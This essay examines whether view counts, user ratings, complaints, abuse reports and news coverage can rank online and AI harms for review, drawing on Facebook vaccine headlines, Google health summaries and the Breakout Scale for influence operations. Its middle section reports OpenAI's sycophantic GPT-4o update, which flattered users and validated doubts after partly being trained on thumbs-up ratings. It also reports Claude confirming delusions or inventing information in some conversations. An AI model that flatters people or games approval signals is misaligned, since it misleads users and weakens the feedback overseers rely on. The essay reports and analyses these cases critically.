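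Agnoli and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google and had a language model grade the summaries against criteria that physicians had written for each question. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the summaries passed. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had also named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those summaries made at least one. One such claim is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. The questions came from a test for chatbots and were longer than typical searches, so the rates may not apply to everyday use, but they suggest that a reviewer who looks only for false statements will pass many harmful answers.

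The pancreatic cancer advice is a hard case for the premise that each view does about equal harm. Most people can safely eat less fat, but the same advice could make a patient too weak for treatment. In a social media feed, nearly all views of it would be harmless, so the view count would overstate the harm. People who see it in search have asked about pancreatic cancer, and many of them are probably patients or relatives who cook for them. Views of a search answer are therefore likely to be a better guide to harm than views of a post.

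The premise that views are predictable also fits search. Views of posts are hard to forecast because a few go viral, but demand for health answers is steadier. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care, a subject that made up only 0.05% of the episodes in an archive of trending Google searches. Parents ask these questions every day, so last month's volume should be a good guide to next month's. The faults also seemed to be common. Only 11% of the AI summaries included any medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor, and when a summary appeared alongside one of Google's older extracts from web pages, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases.

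### What people saw about vaccines on Facebook

Health searches show why exposure might matter more than it seems to, but for those searches nobody has multiplied the number of readers by a measured effect on each reader. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did this for Covid-19 vaccine stories on Facebook in a May 2024 *Science* paper. They defined a story's impact as exposure combined with persuasive influence and set out to measure both.

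VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments on persuasion. In one, 8,603 Americans each saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. The researchers asked participants before and after how willing they were to get vaccinated. A single piece of misinformation lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average. The other experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles. Separate raters scored the headlines for features such as how surprising, plausible or partisan they were. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for one's health. After the researchers controlled for that, whether a headline was false no longer made a significant difference.

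The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021. They multiplied each prediction by the number of Facebook users who had viewed the link.

| | Links that fact-checkers flagged | Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
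| Views | 8.7 million, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links | hundreds of millions |
| Harm per view | higher | lower |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions, per US Facebook user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged links had 46 times the effect of the flagged ones, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. They did less harm per view, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views. One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media never click through, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

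This strongly supports counting views, but it is evidence against counting them only for likely violations. The flagged links accounted for about 2% of the total estimated effect (0.05 of 2.33 points), so a team that reviewed only those links could have prevented no more than that, even if it ranked them perfectly by views. Allen advised platforms to also prioritize reviewing the accounts with the most followers, while protecting free expression. That protection matters a good deal here because the *Tribune* story was true and federal investigators were looking into the death. The researchers counted any drop in vaccination intentions as harm, but a reader may reasonably think that people are entitled to accurate news even if it makes them hesitate, and that the fault was in the headline.

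The numbers have other limitations. Facebook was already showing flagged links to fewer people, so moderation caused part of the 46-fold gap, and the gap doesn't show that flagging was pointless. The data covered only links, and the balance may have been different for photos, videos and plain text posts. The researchers also measured what people said they intended to do just after seeing a headline. They estimated that about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical stories. But 2.3% of Facebook's 233 million US users is about 5.4 million, so the lower figure presumably allows for people who don't follow through.

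Research on propaganda raises a more general objection. In *Maps Without Destinations?*, Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) call the number of views "a very weak indicator" of influence, because people can see a message without taking it in, believing it or acting on it. They want analysts to compare what people did with what they would have done otherwise, and they cite a review of 49 field experiments on US general elections in which campaign contact had an average persuasive effect close to zero. If the average effect per view is zero, the total effect is also zero, however many people see the message. Allen and her colleagues partly meet this objection because their control groups provided the comparison, at least for intentions.

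### When a few people do most of the viewing

Total views, like prevalence, don't show who did the viewing. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reviewed the research on exposure to false and extremist content and found that most people see little of it. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of the exposures to links from dubious websites. On YouTube in late 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of the exposure to extremist channels. Most of these heavy viewers already held extreme views and went looking for the material.

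Budak and colleagues complain that journalists quote large view totals without giving the scale of the platform. For instance, a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had more than 17 million views across social media in 2020. Facebook's 20 most-viewed US posts in one quarter of 2023 had 776.3 million views, which was only 0.04% of what Americans saw there. This is a good reason to doubt that one video changed public opinion nationwide, but it doesn't affect the order of a triage queue, because dividing every post's views by the same total leaves the ranking unchanged.

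When two posts have the same number of views, the one that does more harm can depend on how those views are spread across people. Suppose a million people saw one post once each, and 10,000 people saw another 100 times each. If every view does equal harm, the posts do equal harm. If only the first view has any effect, as with a rumour that people either believe or don't, the widely spread post does 100 times as much harm. If harm grows with the square of a person's exposure, as it might when someone is sliding into an obsession, the concentrated post does 100 times as much. Platforms know how many times each account saw a post, so they could check how concentrated the views are, but they also need to know how harm builds up in a person, which is much harder to find out.

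Budak and colleagues think the risk of real-world harm is greatest in the small, heavily exposed groups, and they want platforms held responsible for those groups in particular. This seems compatible with the vaccine study. The headline about the doctor did harm by slightly influencing a huge number of ordinary readers, while extremist channels, if they do harm, probably do it by strongly influencing a few devoted viewers. Ranking by total views therefore works much better for the headline than for the channels.

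The *Nature* paper drew criticism. Berger (2024), a writer on extremism, stressed that it refutes "three very specific claims", and the paper does cover only effects on mass opinion. Scientific American described a "vigorous debate" among researchers and cited another *Nature* commentary that called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. David Rothschild, a co-author, defended the paper in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), saying that people who come to YouTube for baking videos very rarely end up at Nazi websites. The dispute is mostly about the total amount of harm. Both sides could accept that total views are a poor guide to harm in a small group that repeatedly sees the same material.

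### Whether many small harms outweigh a large one

Even with perfect measurements, someone has to decide whether the harms should be added together. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the standard counterexample to adding them in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on the arm of Jones, who works there, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can't free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones at once rather than wait an hour for the match to end, however many people are watching, because no single viewer could reasonably tell Jones that fifteen minutes of football matters more than his agony, and the viewers' complaints may not be added together.

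The expected-harm formula adds up harms to different people. If a bad night counts as one millionth of a death, a fake video that gives two million people a bad night ranks above a conversation that will certainly end in one death. Most people would strongly object to that ranking. Giving a bad night a much lower value could reverse it, but at any value above zero, enough bad nights would still outrank a death.

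Few philosophers want to stop adding up harms across people, because then saving five lives would be no better than saving one. Many defend limited aggregation, which allows harms to be added only when they are serious enough compared with the gravest harm at stake. Alex Voorhoeve, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), judges whether a harm is serious enough by asking what a person could permissibly do to avoid it herself. If she could refuse to save a stranger's life in order to keep her own legs, then losing one's legs is serious enough to weigh against a death, and enough people losing their legs can outweigh one death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a death, however many there are.

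The main argument that many small harms can outweigh a grave one relies on a series of comparisons. Suppose a large number of lost legs is worse than one death, a larger number of broken legs is worse than those lost legs, and so on until the harm is a bad night. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, enough bad nights are worse than a death. Alastair Norcross adds in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that people already make this kind of trade when they accept a speed limit that will lead to some deaths because a lower one would inconvenience everybody. Defenders of limited aggregation can reply that each driver both gets the convenience and runs the risk. On a social platform, a woman whose address someone has posted gets no benefit when two million strangers are spared a bad night.

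Limited aggregation would also be awkward to build into a queue. A widespread nuisance might outrank a moderate injury when those are the only two cases. If a threat to someone's life then comes in, the nuisance becomes too minor to count, so the moderate injury moves above it, although neither case has changed. Software that scores each post separately can't reorder two posts because a third has arrived. It would be simpler to keep grave harms in a separate queue and use view counts only to rank harms of roughly similar seriousness. Limiting view counts to such comparisons may be a more principled reason for separate queues than the ones platforms usually give.

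This weakens Rose's argument less than it may seem to. Each person in his larger group has only a small chance of getting the disease, but the hundred who get it are seriously ill, so comparing 100 cases with 10 doesn't involve adding up trivial harms. The errors in the liver summaries are similar, since they may seriously harm a few readers and leave the rest unharmed. Each World Cup viewer, by contrast, suffers only a small loss. Two posts can have the same number of views and the same expected harm even if one may seriously harm a few viewers and the other causes every viewer a small loss, and objections such as Scanlon's apply only to the second.

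Some philosophers would object even to Rose's comparison. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends judging a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. By that standard, the people with a 1 in 100 risk have stronger complaints than anybody in the million, so they should come first even though only ten of them will fall ill, compared with a hundred in the larger group. That seems like too much harm to accept in a triage rule, because the hundred are real people whether or not anyone can name them in advance.

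### An answer that one person reads

Private chatbot answers are the hardest case for the premise that content harms by being seen. The premise holds in the sense that bad medical advice can't hurt a user who never reads it. But such an answer usually has only one reader, so triagers can't use view counts to tell one case from another.

The platforms' formulas then stop working as intended. The velocity rule multiplies every probability by one, so it ranks cases only by how likely they are to be violations. A crude limerick that is 95% likely to break the rules goes ahead of a message that is 10% likely to describe a planned overdose. The rule based on remaining views does worse, because an answer has no views left to come once the user has read it, so every case scores zero.

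Counting becomes useful again if the case is a fault in the model and not a single answer. Thousands of people may ask a chatbot about normal liver results and get slightly different wording with the same omission. The company can group those answers and estimate

harm from a fault = people who ask × share who get the faulty answer × share whom it harms × severity

The number of people who ask a question that triggers a fault in a model's answers measures exposure to that fault, as views do for a post. Ranking faults by this number helps engineers decide which to repair first, but it doesn't help a reviewer choose which user's conversation to open.

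A company can also group searches too narrowly when it counts the people exposed. After the liver-test reports, Google removed its summaries for the specific phrases that had been flagged but not for health searches in general, according to Android Authority. If people ask the same thing in 500 other ways, each phrase may reach few people and rank low, even though together they reach a very large number.

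Outsiders can't do this counting. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and no independent researcher can measure the consequences. People who see a false post can object to it, but McNeil (2026) writes in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that nobody else sees a private answer, "so nobody challenges it". In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) joined other health charities in asking the British government for safety standards and proper monitoring of how AI health information affects patients.

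### When to trust the count

Exposure is a sound basis for ranking when three conditions hold. First, the viewers are the ones harmed, so each additional viewer is one more person at risk. Second, the harm, or the risk of it, is small and similar for each person. Third, the damage comes from spread, and enough of that damage is still ahead for a review to prevent. The vaccine headlines met these conditions fairly well in early 2021. In the experiment with debunked posts, the effect did not differ significantly by age, sex, party or earlier intentions. The most popular links also had far more views than the rest.

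Two posts need not be very similar for a reviewer to compare them by view count, as long as the gap in views is larger than any plausible gap in harm per view. The *Tribune* headline had 549 times as many views as a flagged falsehood with 100,000 views would have, so the falsehood would need to do 549 times as much harm per view to match it. Even if the headline lowered vaccination intentions by only 0.2 percentage points, the falsehood would have to lower them by about 110, which is impossible. But if one post may give its viewers a bad night and another may get somebody killed, the harm could differ by a factor of a million or more, and a reviewer could not rely on a 549-fold gap in views to decide which to open first.

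## Likes, ratings, complaints and news coverage as signals of harm

A view count shows that people saw something, but not what it did to them. Reactions seem to come closer, because someone who shares a post, rates an answer, files a complaint or writes a news story has at least noticed it. But people react only if they notice a problem, mind it and find it worth the trouble to respond. A count of reactions mixes all this with the harm:

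reactions = people affected × share who notice × share of those who respond

Suppose one chatbot fault harms 100,000 people and 1% of them complain, while another harms 10,000 people equally badly and 20% complain. The company gets 1,000 complaints about the first and 2,000 about the second, so ranking by complaints puts the smaller problem first. This calculation also leaves out reactions from people the problem never affected and from accounts with no person behind them.

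### A dial for artificial views

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Its operators, whom Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, used Anthropic's Claude models to build it and sold access to it. They ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. They ran each account like an ordinary user's for a while before putting it to work, and they kept changing its internet address to keep X from detecting it.

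The platform's dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views to support the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, though it does not say that he or his office knew. The dashboard for one senior government official showed figures in the millions. Those figures came from the operators' software, and Anthropic could not verify them.

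If X had ranked posts for review by views and failed to spot the fakes, the operators could have moved a post up the queue by changing a number on a dashboard. A view by a fake account misleads nobody directly, although a large total may persuade real visitors that a politician is popular. The same operators fabricated intelligence dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Such a dossier could ruin someone with hardly any views if one prosecutor or newspaper editor believed it.

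A platform can subtract fake views before it ranks anything, but the ranking then depends on how well the platform detects fake accounts. An attacker could also buy views for harmless posts that look like violations to keep reviewers busy. Anthropic doesn't report that the Malaysian operators tried this, but the operators' dashboard would have made it easy.

Genuine engagement is more useful, because a post that people are sharing quickly will probably get more views. The pattern of engagement can also be informative, even when the total isn't. In one case, Anthropic found signs of coordination when a network of fake news sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Most of the fake accounts promoting the sites were created in the same two months. Those dates could help a reviewer spot the coordination even if the posts had very few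 likes.

### Ratings can rise with the harm

Chatbot companies let users give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which records what they thought of it at the time. These ratings work well for faults that users can see, such as code that won't run. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the company found in April 2025 that a thumbs-up is harder to interpret.

That month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

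OpenAI used user ratings twice. During training, a set of reward signals scored the model's responses, and the training software made high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, OpenAI also tested the new model with a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and amount of use suggested that they liked it.

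Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to check their impressions. It relied on users' favorable feedback and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By the Sunday after the release, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

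Using ratings in both training and testing made the test a weaker check than it looked. A model trained partly to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were more independent of the training signal, which was a reason to take them seriously even though there were few testers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such evidence even when user tests look good. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, and OpenAI says only that they probably amplified it.

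*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. The study used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The study measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

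The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table combines the two samples, using the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last two columns compare thumbs-up rates with the average for all rated conversations.

| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | How common severe cases are | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where the distortion seemed to have happened |
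|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | above average | above average |
| Value judgments | The user relies on Claude for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 | above average | below average |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions | 1 in 6,000 | above average | below average |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting beliefs. A reviewer who started with the thumbs-down conversations would tend to reach such cases late, and using a thumbs-up to clear a flagged conversation would be worse.

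The last column suggests why the ratings mislead. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, regretted it, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". By then they knew something had gone wrong, and their ratings were lower. Users who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to give the conversation a low rating. A company that asked for a second rating a week later might catch many of the regretted messages, but probably few of the false beliefs.

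There are reasons for caution about these results. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Many of the worst conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who talk to a chatbot for that long may like it more. The classifier agreed with human labellers to within one level more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". People who rate conversations are also unusual, though this matters less when both sides of the comparison come from them. The pattern held across all subjects, so higher ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones can't fully explain it.

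Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. So the bias in raw ratings need not carry over fully into training, but this model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, did not make disempowering answers less common either.

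### The people who don't complain

A complaint seems to be better evidence of harm than a missing thumbs-up because someone took the trouble to report a problem, but most people don't complain. Arturo Bejar ran the engineering teams responsible for user safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 to consult for Instagram for two years. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of Instagram users surveyed had a bad experience in a given week. Only 1% of them reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of a million users, that would be 510,000 with a bad experience, 5,100 who reported the content and about 100 who got it taken down.

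The number of complaints also depends on the design of the reporting form. During Bejar's first period at Facebook, only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the steps for reporting bullying and harassment. After his team rewrote the questions in language they had tested with teenagers and covered a wider range of problems, the share rose to 82%. The count of completed reports would have risen sharply even if the teenagers were treating each other the same as before.

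Bejar's team also learned that well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break Facebook's rules. In half of the incidents that teenagers described as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. This means complaints can't simply be counted as violations, but it is also the best argument for reading them. The message "See you after school" looks ordinary to a reviewer who doesn't know, as the girl who received it does, that the boy who sent it has been threatening her.

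Meta prefers to cite prevalence. In March 2026, Instagram's director of data science told a New Mexico jury that banned content made up 0.35% of what teenagers see there, according to Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram*. This figure and Bejar's sound as if one of them must be wrong, but they can both be right. If a share p of posts breaks the rules and violations are spread evenly, the chance that someone who views n posts will see at least one is

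1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.35% of views are of violating posts, a teenager who views 200 posts in a week has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one violation, and one who views 1,000 has a 97% chance. Most users can therefore have a bad experience even when violations make up a tiny share of views.

The two figures also cover different things. The 51% comes from the *Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) Survey* (Instagram, 2024), which became public as a court exhibit. In mid-2021, Instagram's researchers asked each person in a random sample of users about five issues, chosen at random from a list of 22, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five in the previous week. The list included bullying and unwanted sexual advances, but also too many adverts, repeated app crashes and the feeling that too few people saw one's posts. The 51% is therefore a poor estimate of how many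 people suffered serious harm. It also underestimates how many had any of the 22 problems, because the researchers asked each person about only five.

The figures for particular harms are more useful. Bejar testified that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. Among respondents of all ages who had received such advances, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages. A direct message usually has one recipient, so it would add almost nothing to a measure based on views. Complaints would not have made up for this, because as late as September 2023 Bejar knew of no way for a minor to flag a conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

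Surveys can also mislead a triage team that ranks problems by how often they happen. The Instagram researchers multiplied the share of people who had each problem by how many times it happened to them. By this measure, seeing too many adverts ranked first and impersonation ranked last. Yet people who had been impersonated took more action in response than people with any other problem, and they were the most likely to say it had discouraged them from posting.

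Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. He was also asked there about a survey in which 19% of users aged 13 to 15 reported seeing unwanted nudity, according to Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram* (2026). His criticism has some basis, because people forget when something happened, and Instagram's researchers revised their estimate of the share of young teenagers receiving unwanted advances from 24.4% to 13%. But even if the true figure were half that, about one in fifteen would still receive them every week, which is too many to dismiss on the grounds that the survey was imprecise.

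Courts have since heard much of this evidence but have not settled which measure is better. The New Mexico jury was deciding whether Meta had broken consumer law, not whether prevalence is a good measure of harm. It found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children, and it set a penalty of $375 million, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta said it would appeal. After a second phase of the trial, the judgment was worth $942 million, including five years of measures to reduce the harm, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

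At a federal trial that opened in California in August 2026, Bejar testified that Meta's metric for harm was "very narrow", Tech Brew reported. An advisory jury was due to consider whether a long list of Meta's public statements had been deceptive, but Meta settled in the second week and the trial ended without a verdict. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to resolve claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

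### What a child-abuse report counts

Companies file reports as well as users. US law requires online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

A report of an old image that software recognised from its digital fingerprint counts the same in the total as a report of a new photograph of a child whom the user is abusing now. Both are serious, but the second is far more urgent because the police may be able to reach the child. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023 and identified roughly 64,000 of them, fewer than one in 500, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The proportion at OpenAI may be quite different, but OpenAI's total doesn't show it. The total can also rise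 because ChatGPT has more users or because OpenAI's detection has improved.

Scans of AI training data can distort the count even more. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found the material in data gathered to train its models. Amazon did not say where the images came from, and NCMEC said this left the police with little to act on. Amazon was checking files before training on them, while a report from a chatbot company may concern a user who has a child in the house. Judged by the number of reports, Amazon's AI work would still look much more dangerous to children than OpenAI's.

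None of this is a reason to file fewer reports, because scanning keeps abuse images out of AI models, and a company with a very low count may not be scanning. But the total would be much more useful for triage if companies separated new images from previously known ones, uploads from text requests, and user material from training data. They could also state how often they had information that might identify a child or a suspect.

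### Incidents that journalists write about

Researchers and governments who want to know how AI goes wrong can't see companies' queues, so they often rely on public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. A new incident needs a report published outside the database. Unpublished cases can be added only as "variants" of a similar incident already there.

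The AI Incident Database's counts track published reports rather than separate cases of misuse, as *Incident 1054* shows. In April 2025, Anthropic published a report on several misuses of Claude. One customer ran more than 100 social media bots for political clients, another tested leaked passwords for security cameras, a third ran a recruitment scam aimed at Eastern Europeans, and a beginner developed sophisticated malware. The editors filed all four cases as a single incident and dated it to the report's publication, although Anthropic had detected the cases in March. The entry's report count of five consists of Anthropic's own account and four articles about it.

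Someone counting incidents would therefore record one event where there were four, and someone counting reports would record five. Neither number depends on how many people lost money or had strangers watching them through their own cameras. The headlines of the four articles were also uneven, with two entirely about the political bots and none mentioning the job scam or the cameras.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated collection. Its monitor scans news from around the world, uses machine learning to pick out articles about AI incidents and hazards, and groups articles that describe the same event. Nobody has to submit a case, but the method still favours events with a lot of coverage. Suppose the software recognises half of all relevant articles and its misses are independent. An incident with one article then has a 50% chance of being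 included, one with ten articles has a 99.9% chance, and one with no articles has no chance. The OECD accepts that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents.

The resulting bias favours famous companies, striking stories and countries with a busy press over harms that people keep private, such as intimate-image abuse, and faults too dull to make a story. It can also make open companies look worse than secretive ones. Incident 1054, for example, is on record largely because Anthropic published its own findings. A rise in the yearly total may mean that AI is causing more harm or that more journalists are covering it. Companies also select what they disclose. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse.

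News coverage still has a large advantage over the other reactions because a good reporter can interview the victim, consult experts and publish what a company would rather keep quiet. A count from a company's own logs depends on what the company chose to look for. The Guardian's investigation of Google's AI health summaries uncovered errors that ordinary users could not be expected to notice, and Google acted on some of them.

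Google's next steps show the risk of letting publicity decide what gets fixed first. After Google removed the liver-test summaries, the Guardian tried slight variations on the same questions, such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for "liver function test"), and AI summaries still appeared. Patients who typed the abbreviation faced much the same risk as those who typed the full question, but only the full question had been in the news. Summaries on cancer and mental health that the Guardian had criticised also stayed up, and Google said that they linked to reputable sources.

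## Measuring AI-assisted influence operations by how far they spread

When a reporter repeats an influence operation's fabricated story without checking it, she brings the story to new readers, so investigators treat her article as a sign of how far the operation has spread. OpenAI and Anthropic both grade the operations they find with the Breakout Scale, which is built on this idea.

Ben Nimmo, a researcher of online propaganda who later joined OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020. Whenever investigators expose an operation, journalists and politicians ask whether it made a difference, and usually nobody can tell. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, stressed how hard it is to measure a campaign's effects even with good evidence that it took place. A researcher would need to know what people believed before and after the campaign, and what they would have believed without it. According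 to Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, even the operators find this difficult, and outside investigators often lack reliable information about the operators' goals.

Investigators have to decide which operation to pursue and whether to publish before anyone can study its effects. At that point they have only posts, articles and public statements. Nimmo based his scale solely on this kind of evidence, which other people can see and check. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020), the scale lets analysts compare operations without measuring changes in anyone's behaviour. This makes it practical, but critics object that it leaves those changes out.

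### Six categories

Nimmo gave a fuller account in a chapter of Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). An investigator has to find out how many communities have seen the content and how many platforms it is on. A community, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper, is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source. Platforms include traditional media and celebrities' statements as well as social networks.

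| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content is on one platform and in one community | Twitter bots that retweet one another and that nobody else retweets |
| Two | It is on several platforms but has not reached new communities, or has reached several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response |
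| Three | It is on several platforms, and several communities are sharing it on each | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported on it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets by Russian trolls |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiled leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
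| Six | It causes, or poses a credible risk of causing, a direct effect in the real world, policy or diplomacy | Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation known as Indian Chronicles |

The scale measures how many boundaries content has crossed rather than how many people have seen it. A fiercely partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers can stay in Category One because its followers already agree with it and it isn't gaining new converts.

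Category Six is an exception because it doesn't depend only on spread. In the 2020 version, an operation belonged there if it triggered a policy response or some other concrete action, or if it included a call for violence. Taken literally, this would have ranked a call for violence that nobody read above a forgery that fooled the national press. By 2022 Nimmo had narrowed the test to require that operators show, in a detailed and specific way, the intent and apparent ability to cause a real-world effect. Vague threats do not count, but arranging rallies for two hostile groups at the same time and place does. An operation with a small audience can therefore still reach Category Six, and an investigator who applies the test carefully can take account of severity, though only in the top category.

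Nimmo meant the scale to guide triage by counting breakouts instead of views. An investigator who finds leads to two operations can pursue the one in the higher category first. With a Category One or Two operation, it may be better to keep watching until there is firm evidence of who is behind it. With a Category Three operation, he suggests telling the platforms but not yet the public, since a news story could push it into Category Four. Categories Five and Six are more likely to merit immediate exposure.

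He said that the scale measures only potential impact. "Being seen by an audience is not enough for success", but not being seen is an indicator of failure. This reasoning supports low ratings better than high ones. If only fake accounts saw a post, it can't have changed many minds, but if a newspaper repeated it, readers may have believed it or ignored it.

A low category is also a poor reason to stop investigating an operation, because a rating describes one moment and the category can change overnight. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, was in Category Two when it posted a video that only its own accounts shared. It reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted another of its videos to his 1.7 million followers. Secondary Infektion was nearly always in Category Two until Corbyn unveiled the trade documents it had leaked, just weeks before an election. Investigators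 could trace that leak because others had studied the operation's habits while it was still failing.

### How OpenAI uses the scale

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) rates three operations whose members had used ChatGPT. The first, which OpenAI named "Trolling Stone", produced articles and comments about the arrest in Argentina of Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged leader of a Russian cult, and attacked the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage of him. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions. But regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles, so OpenAI placed it towards the low end of Category Four.

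The second, "No Bell", got the same rating. A user who was probably in Russia wrote articles praising Russia and criticising the West, and African news websites published them. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI could not establish that he existed. The third, "Fish Food", supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and to other accounts with no declared link to Rybar. OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick up the operation's content, and it rated the operation at the top of Category Three.

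An operation with a few hundred followers therefore ranks above one that feeds a channel with 1.4 million subscribers. This order arguably makes sense, because a news site lends a story credibility and brings it to people who would never follow a Russian Telegram channel, while many of Rybar's subscribers presumably share its views already. But a regional website may have few readers, and OpenAI doesn't say how many people read the Argentine articles. By adding "low end" and "top end", OpenAI partly acknowledges that the two cases are close, but sorting operations strictly by category would lose that information.

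The category also leaves out what the Fish Food operators were planning. One of them had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with a network of local agents and large public events. Another prompt described a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans, so it had no breakout to record. A reviewer deciding which account to investigate further might still care more about the plans than the tweets.

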